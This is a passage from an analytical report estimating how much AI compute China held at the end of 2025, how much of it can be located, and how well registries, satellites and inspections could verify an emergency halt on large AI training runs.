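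- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

An unmonitored group of 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) could complete a training run that needed approval, but it would take two years to reach the banned level. If the limit were 1,000 H100e, an unmonitored group could reach that level in less than 12 days. Even with the limit at 16, an owner could spread 10,000 H100e across 625 rooms, with 16 in each, and try to train one model across them all.

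To find chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### Chips outside any registry

The Chip Security Act would do little about chips already sold. Its requirement for location checks would apply to chips exported or transferred abroad, and it could start as late as a year after enactment. Chipmakers might be able to add location checks to some older chips through software, but smugglers' customers would have no reason to install it. The requirement also would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

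A registry run by the US government would also leave out chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers, which make up about half of the compute inside China by ChinaTalk's count. If it had existed from the start, it would have listed the smuggled chips by serial number, but perhaps only with their last confirmed address in Malaysia or Singapore. Scher and colleagues' plan would cover Huawei, but only because it assumes China helps lead the coalition.

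States that refuse to join a halt could block inspectors and disconnect their chips from the verification servers. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must therefore cover every country, and they propose sanctions against holdouts.

Location checks would become less informative once an emergency halt began, even in a country that cooperated. A chip would stop responding whether its owner had switched it off as ordered or had unplugged it from the network and kept it running. Inspectors could get each unresponsive chip's address from the registry, but they would have to go there to find out whether the chip was still running.

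## Combining the estimates and finding the unlocated share

No single method covers every AI chip in China. Company accounts leave out smuggled chips, customs records leave out chips made in China, and satellite images cover only sites that analysts have already found. Analysts therefore have to combine partial estimates into a national total, then work out how much of it they can trace to specific buildings.

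### A total for the end of 2025

Epoch AI supplies most of the parts. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. It also states that the publicly alleged cases, almost 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic part at about 1.2 million H100e:

1.2 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.9 million H100e

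Ownership data support the 1.2 million estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten take a figure of 1.12 million from the same data. These figures cover only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's numbers for nine smaller Chinese designers add another 200,000 H100e, which would raise the total to about 2.1 million.

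The 90% interval for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. For the rest, ChinaTalk's ranges for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips are a reasonable guide. If their errors are independent, the two ranges together run from 26% below the central estimate to 16% above it, or from 0.89 to 1.40 million H100e around a center of 1.2 million. Independent errors partly cancel, so the distances from the center combine as squares:

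- Below the center: √(0.31² + 0.37²) = 0.48 million
- Above the center: √(0.20² + 0.94²) = 0.96 million

The total is therefore 1.9 million H100e, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 million. Uncertainty about smuggling accounts for nearly all of the upper half of that range, so better data on Huawei's output would do little to narrow it.

### Matching the other totals

The other published totals use different dates, units and sets of chips, so the last column of the table converts each to H100e inside China at the end of 2025.

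| Estimate | Published figure | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's parts | 1.2 million + 660,000 | None | 1.9 million (1.4–2.8 million) |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 2.8 million | Subtract chips rented abroad | 1.8 million (1.4–2.7 million) |
| Epoch AI, from imports | About 10% of world compute | Multiply by 20.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Chinese government | 1,590 EFLOPS | Divide by the H100's 16-bit speed | 1.6 million |
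| ChinaTalk, from use | 2.8 million | Subtract chips rented abroad | 1.8 million (0.9–4.6 million) |
| ChinaTalk, from use, corrected | 1.4 million | Subtract chips rented abroad | 0.3 million (0–1.7 million) |

The import-based result assumes that China's 10% share, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, had not changed much since the end of 2025. Legal purchases and Chinese production make up only 6–7% of the world total, so the 10% must include a lot of smuggled compute. The match with 1.9 million is independent evidence if Chinese customs recorded the smuggled servers as ordinary imports, but it is automatic if Epoch AI took the smuggled part from its own smuggling study.

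The official figure of 1.6 million H100e is best compared with the chips that owners would willingly declare, which total 1.4 million (the 1.2 million plus the smaller designers' 200,000). The official figure is about 15% higher. Some owners may have declared smuggled chips, or the ministry may have included old cards and unfinished sites or counted some servers twice. If many companies reported the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros, the true figure could be as low as 0.8 million.

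The last two rows differ because ChinaTalk's use-based calculation allows for idle chips twice. The corrected calculation implies only 300,000 H100e inside China. That is far too few, because legal H20 and H800 purchases alone exceed it. The most likely explanation is that ChinaTalk underestimated demand. The use-based method is therefore too weak to support or contradict any of the other totals.

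### Shared sources, double counting and chance

Averaging the results in the table would make the answer look far more certain than it is. If n estimates have the same typical error σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

If five estimates are each typically off by 40% and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 18%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is typically off by 35%, which is hardly better than a single estimate.

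These estimates are probably highly correlated. ChinaTalk takes its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei figures from Epoch AI's data, and both smuggling estimates use the Center for a New American Security's model of Chinese vendors. Epoch AI's import-based share also depends on an estimate of Chinese chip production. Even the satellite estimates depend partly on sales, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its ownership data.

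The official total is the most independent, because the ministry gathers data from site owners and doesn't rely on Nvidia's accounts. Electricity statistics are also independent, but they only set a loose upper limit. It is better to pick the best source for each group of chips, add the groups up, and check the sum against the official and electricity figures.

Smuggled chips are easy to count twice. Epoch AI added them to its ownership database on April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, but the explanatory text of its *AI Chip Owners* describes the Chinese figures as excluding them. The current Chinese figure is 1.9 million H100e, and adding 660,000 for smuggling would wrongly raise it to about 2.5 million. Smuggled chips can also be counted twice in a world total, because Nvidia's sales already include every smuggled Nvidia chip. An analyst who assigns 660,000 H100e of them to China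 therefore has to subtract the same amount from some other owner.

Some agreement will also arise by chance. If five people each guessed a total at random between 1 million and 4 million, with guesses spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there would be an 80% chance that at least two guesses were within 10% of each other. In its use-based estimate, the newsletter ChinaTalk acknowledged that its two matching totals could be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize".

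### What a large disagreement would reveal

A gap between two totals is informative only if it is larger than their errors. A secret stock of 500,000 H100e would bring China's total to about 2.4 million, which is still well inside the interval, so none of these comparisons could rule it out.

The gap between the official total and the supply count may be growing. The official figure for June 2026, 2,185 EFLOPS, converts to 2.2 million H100e. Adding half of Huawei's expected 2026 output to the 1.4 million H100e of declarable chips gives only 1.8 million, so the gap has grown from 0.2 million to 0.4 million in six months. New chips from the smaller designers and a wider official count could each explain part of the increase. If the gap kept growing, analysts would have good reason to suspect that the supply count was missing a source of chips or that the ministry was counting capacity that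 doesn't exist. An official total far below the supply count would suggest undeclared or military sites.

When use appears to outgrow supply, hidden chips are a less likely explanation. ChinaTalk estimated that if the work of answering users grew by a factor of 2, 5 or 10 during 2026, the total compute needed by the end of the year would be about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e. Huawei's expected production and Nvidia's licensed sales would together add less than 1 million H100e that year. Even a doubling of use would seem to require more than 1 million H100e beyond that supply. Companies could instead meet the demand by keeping their chips busier, running more efficient models or renting more capacity abroad.

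Some large disagreements come only from using different units. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* cites IDC figures of about 4 million AI cards delivered in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. That is twice Epoch AI's total for all years, but IDC counted cards, while Epoch AI counted H100e. At the average speed of the chips on ChinaTalk's list, 1.65 million Chinese cards equal about 610,000 H100e.

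The Nvidia count of 2.2 million cards must also include many products cheaper than the H20. The low end of Epoch AI's price range for the H20 is $10,000, and at that price 2.2 million cards would have cost $22 billion. Epoch AI estimates that China's H20 imports totaled almost $18 billion over the whole period before the 2025 ban.

Differences in coverage can be just as misleading. Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI compute, which would be 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. That share appears to come from an older list of large AI systems, which covered only 10–20% of world capacity. ChinaTalk states that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, but more than a third of that compute is in other countries, so the figure doesn't support the 15% share.

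### The located share

Epoch AI's directory includes five Chinese sites that are already operating.

| Site | H100e at the end of March 2026 | Latest H100e |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 19,000 | 81,000 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 0–53,000 | 53,000 |
| Envision Galaxy | 0 | 48,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Total | 174,000–227,000 | 337,000 |

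The range for Wuhu allows for anything from an empty site to its latest estimate. Dividing the latest sum by the total for the end of 2025 gives 18%, but this compares sites from late 2026 with chips from a year earlier. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* assumes a delay of three months, and so compares the sites operating at the end of March 2026 with all chips sold through 2025. The same method for China gives:

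174,000 to 227,000 ÷ 1.86 million = 9–12%

The located share could be from 6% to 16%, given the full interval for the national total. Worldwide, Epoch AI had located 26% at the same date.

The denominator for the latest figures should be the chips available by about September 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, or about 880,000 H100e. Adding three quarters of that brings China's total to 2.5 million H100e, so the located share is about 13%. Newly smuggled chips would lower that share. The worldwide located share has meanwhile risen to 46%.

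Mismatched dates have affected published figures too. In November 2025, Epoch AI compared 2.5 million H100e at 13 American sites with a world total of about 15 million, and put the sites' share at 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten report this as 15% of the 20.2 million chips worldwide, but the same sites held 12% of that larger total.

The Chinese sum is uncertain, mainly because of Bayin Ulanqab, which accounts for over a third of it. Epoch AI estimates that the campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, but lists ByteDance only speculatively as its owner and user. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* assigns Nvidia H20s to Alibaba's Zhangbei site, which provides 32,000 H100e from 169 megawatts. If Bayin Ulanqab also used H20s, its 221 megawatts would support about 42,000 H100e instead of 123,000, and China's located share would fall from 13% to 10%.

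Half of Zhangbei's estimated compute also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that three of the six buildings started up in early January 2026. In the latest satellite image, from December 2025, two of these buildings had snow in the fan openings of some new chillers, which warm air from a working chiller would have melted. The third still had construction equipment around it. Epoch AI counted only the other three buildings as operating at that time.

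The directory is not meant to be complete because, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site generally needs to reach about 100 megawatts of IT power when finished to be listed, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. At the efficiency implied by Epoch AI's Horinger estimate, 100 megawatts supports 48,000 H100e. China also legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s equivalent to about 217,000 H100e, mostly before 2024, and many are probably in older buildings that the directory leaves out. Federal Reserve staff treat Epoch AI's earlier Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

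Other analysts have much longer lists. Baxtel, a data center directory, reports that SemiAnalysis examined 1,000 data centers and found more than 24 gigawatts of operating capacity in China. At Horinger's efficiency and a PUE of 1.4, all 1.9 million H100e would need only 5.5 gigawatts, so most of China's AI chips could be in buildings whose addresses SemiAnalysis has. But the list covers data centers of every kind, and an inspector would still need to find out which ones contain AI chips.

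### Known owners, unknown sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the world's 20.2 million chips into 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced to named companies, 1.12 million in China, and 3.36 million with other owners. They call the units chips, but Epoch AI's figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e). The difference matters because they guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further research, and a million H100e could be about 400,000 B200s.

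Combining this split with the directory gives a rough picture of the world at the end of March 2026.

| What analysts know | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and site, in most cases | 5.2 million | 26% |
| Named owner, but no listed site | At least 10.5 million | At least 52% |
| No named owner and no listed site | Up to 4.5 million | Up to 22% |

The largest group of unlocated chips has a known owner but no listed site. Google owns around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies together own 71%. These companies know where their chips are, and a government that regulates them could require them to disclose the locations.

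The last row, Epoch AI's "Other" category, is what remains after Epoch AI subtracts the owners it tracks, so it doesn't measure hidden chips. It includes some companies, such as Tesla, to keep the charts simple, even when Epoch AI has a confident estimate for them. Until April 15, 2026, it also included about 1 million H100e that didn't exist, because Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly. That error was as large as the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

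Epoch AI hasn't divided the Chinese 1.12 million among companies, but the sellers presumably know most of the first buyers. The final owners of smuggled chips, however, have good reason to stay unknown. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e came from the "Other" category, they made up about a fifth of it.

For chips sold by the end of 2025, the Chinese picture looks like this:

| Chips in China | H100e | Share | Who could identify them |
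|---|---|---|---|
| At a site in Epoch AI's directory | 0.2 million | 11% | Anyone |
| Legal or Chinese-made, no listed site | 1.0 million | 54% | Sellers, owners and probably the ministry |
| Smuggled | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 35% | Dealers and users, and investigators in a few cases |

This assumes that none of the smuggled chips are at the located sites, which is consistent with Epoch AI assigning Ascends and H20s to those sites. The compute in the middle row would be fairly easy to locate if the Chinese government cooperated, but foreign analysts working alone have addresses for very little of it.

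### Comparing the tools

The delays in the table are approximate, and the last column refers to the country whose chips an analyst is trying to count.

| Tool | National total | Locations | Delay | Smallest thing it can detect | Needs the state's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | One number of uncertain scope | None published | 3–8 weeks | A declared site, for officials only | Yes |
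| Company accounts | Good for Nvidia, rough for Huawei | None | About a month after each quarter | Sales of one chip model | No |
| Customs records | Imports only | Port, sometimes the receiver | 1–2 months | One shipment | No, if trading partners publish |
| Court cases and dealers | Smuggled chips, within a wide range | An occasional buyer | Months to years | A few chips | No |
| Satellite images | A minimum | Address and rough size | Days to months | About 10 megawatts | No |
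| Electricity records | An upper limit | Address, from customer records | Minutes for a utility, months for the public | About 10 megawatts, among many similar loads | Yes, for customer records |
| AI use | Very rough | None | Months | Nothing below the national total | No |
| Registry with location checks | Exact for registered chips | Each chip | Seconds to days | One chip | Yes |

Satellite imagery is the only method that regularly lets outsiders locate computing sites without the state's help. Methods that can detect a single chip depend on cooperation, an informant or a smuggler's mistake.

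### What a halt would miss

An emergency halt in China that relied on only one of these tools would miss most of the chips in nearly every case. The table uses the central total of 1.9 million H100e.

| The halt relies only on | H100e it would miss |
|---|---|
| Owners' declarations | About 0.7 million, if nobody declared smuggled chips |
| Nvidia's and AMD's lists of Chinese customers | About 1.4 million |
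| Customs records | At least 0.7 million made by Huawei, plus undeclared imports |
| Court cases | About 1.7 million |
| Epoch AI's directory | 1.6–1.7 million |
| Utilities' records of large customers | Small sites and those with their own power |
| A registry of newly made chips | All 1.9 million |
| Estimates of AI use | All 1.9 million |

Declarations would work best only if the government were honest and its companies mostly honest. A state that opposed the halt could decline to collect them, and the directory would then be more useful, even though it covers only about a tenth of the chips.

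Using several tools helps less when they miss the same chips. Suppose declarations miss 35% of the compute, satellites miss 90% and informants miss 50%. If the misses were independent, all three would miss 35% × 90% × 50%, or 16%, which is about 290,000 H100e. But an owner who bought smuggled chips is more likely to leave them undeclared, put them in an ordinary building and employ few people. If satellites and informants miss every undeclared chip, the three tools together still miss 35%, or 650,000 H100e.

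Whether that matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed bans on training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. One H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The table shows how many runs of each size the 660,000 smuggled H100e could complete in that time if their owners grouped them perfectly.

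| Training run | H100e needed | Possible runs at once | What the site would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 130,000 | 5 | Slightly larger than Bayin Ulanqab |
| 10²⁶ operations | 13,000 | 50 | A building with unusually heavy cooling |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,300 | 500 | A building cooled like a hotel or hospital |
| 10²⁴ operations | 130 | 5,000 | Little more than a shipping container |

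If only runs of 10²⁷ operations were dangerous, a halt could work despite a large number of scattered chips, because inspectors would need to find only a few enormous sites. If runs of 10²⁵ operations were also dangerous, a single dealer's order could supply enough chips for one. The 2,000 chips in one reported smuggling deal, if they were H100s, could complete such a run in less than 90 days.

Better training methods lower the compute that a given model needs. If the requirement halved every year, an assumed rate, the threshold would move down one row of the table about every three years and four months. Chip failures would reduce the stock more slowly. With 5% of chips failing each year, 77% of the 660,000 H100e would still work after five years, while each run would need only 1/32 as much compute. The remaining chips could then support about 25 times as many dangerous runs as the full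 stock could at the start.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as an agreement's threshold falls, the search for hidden capacity would fail first. They think governments could control new chips for longer, because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They are equally optimistic about chips already under inspection, since each one can be monitored however small the threshold. Their argument is convincing for chips that depend on this supply chain but weaker for Huawei's, which increasingly come from Chinese factories. They also leave out gaming cards and general-purpose processors, which could become useful for dangerous training if the threshold fell far enough.

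The American part of a halt is easier to check because the compute is more concentrated. Colossus 2 now has 1.475 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, which is almost 80% of China's estimated total for the end of 2025. The five located Chinese sites average 67,000 H100e. Inspectors could confirm that Colossus 2 had stopped by visiting one site, but they would need to visit about 22 Chinese sites of that average size to check the same amount of compute.

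### Countries that import all their chips

For a country with no AI chip production of its own, such as Malaysia, the calculation is simpler:

chips in the country = imports − re-exports − retired chips

Customs records and sellers' accounts can cover nearly all legal arrivals, and nobody needs to estimate factory yields or memory supplies. The main uncertainty is how many chips have left. Suppose a country imported 300,000 H100e, give or take 15,000, and re-exported 100,000, give or take 50,000. Ignoring retired chips, 200,000 remain, give or take about 52,000, and almost all of the error comes from the re-exports. Megaspeed's missing chips are an example, because its imports are much better documented than where the hardware went afterwards.

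Foreign suppliers also have more influence in such countries. They can refuse new sales, require location checks on the chips they sell, and name the buyers. Many of the largest sites belong to international companies that publicize them, and Epoch AI's directory includes two in Johor, DayOne Nusajaya and DayOne Kempas. An American order to Oracle could apply to its chips in Malaysia even before the Malaysian government acted.

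A halt in China alone would leave data centers running in the countries where Chinese companies rent chips. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies rent roughly 1 million H100e abroad, which may well exceed all the compute smuggled into China. The rented chips would be easier to shut down than the smuggled ones, because their owners know their customers and most of the sites are probably large, but the host countries would have to join the halt.
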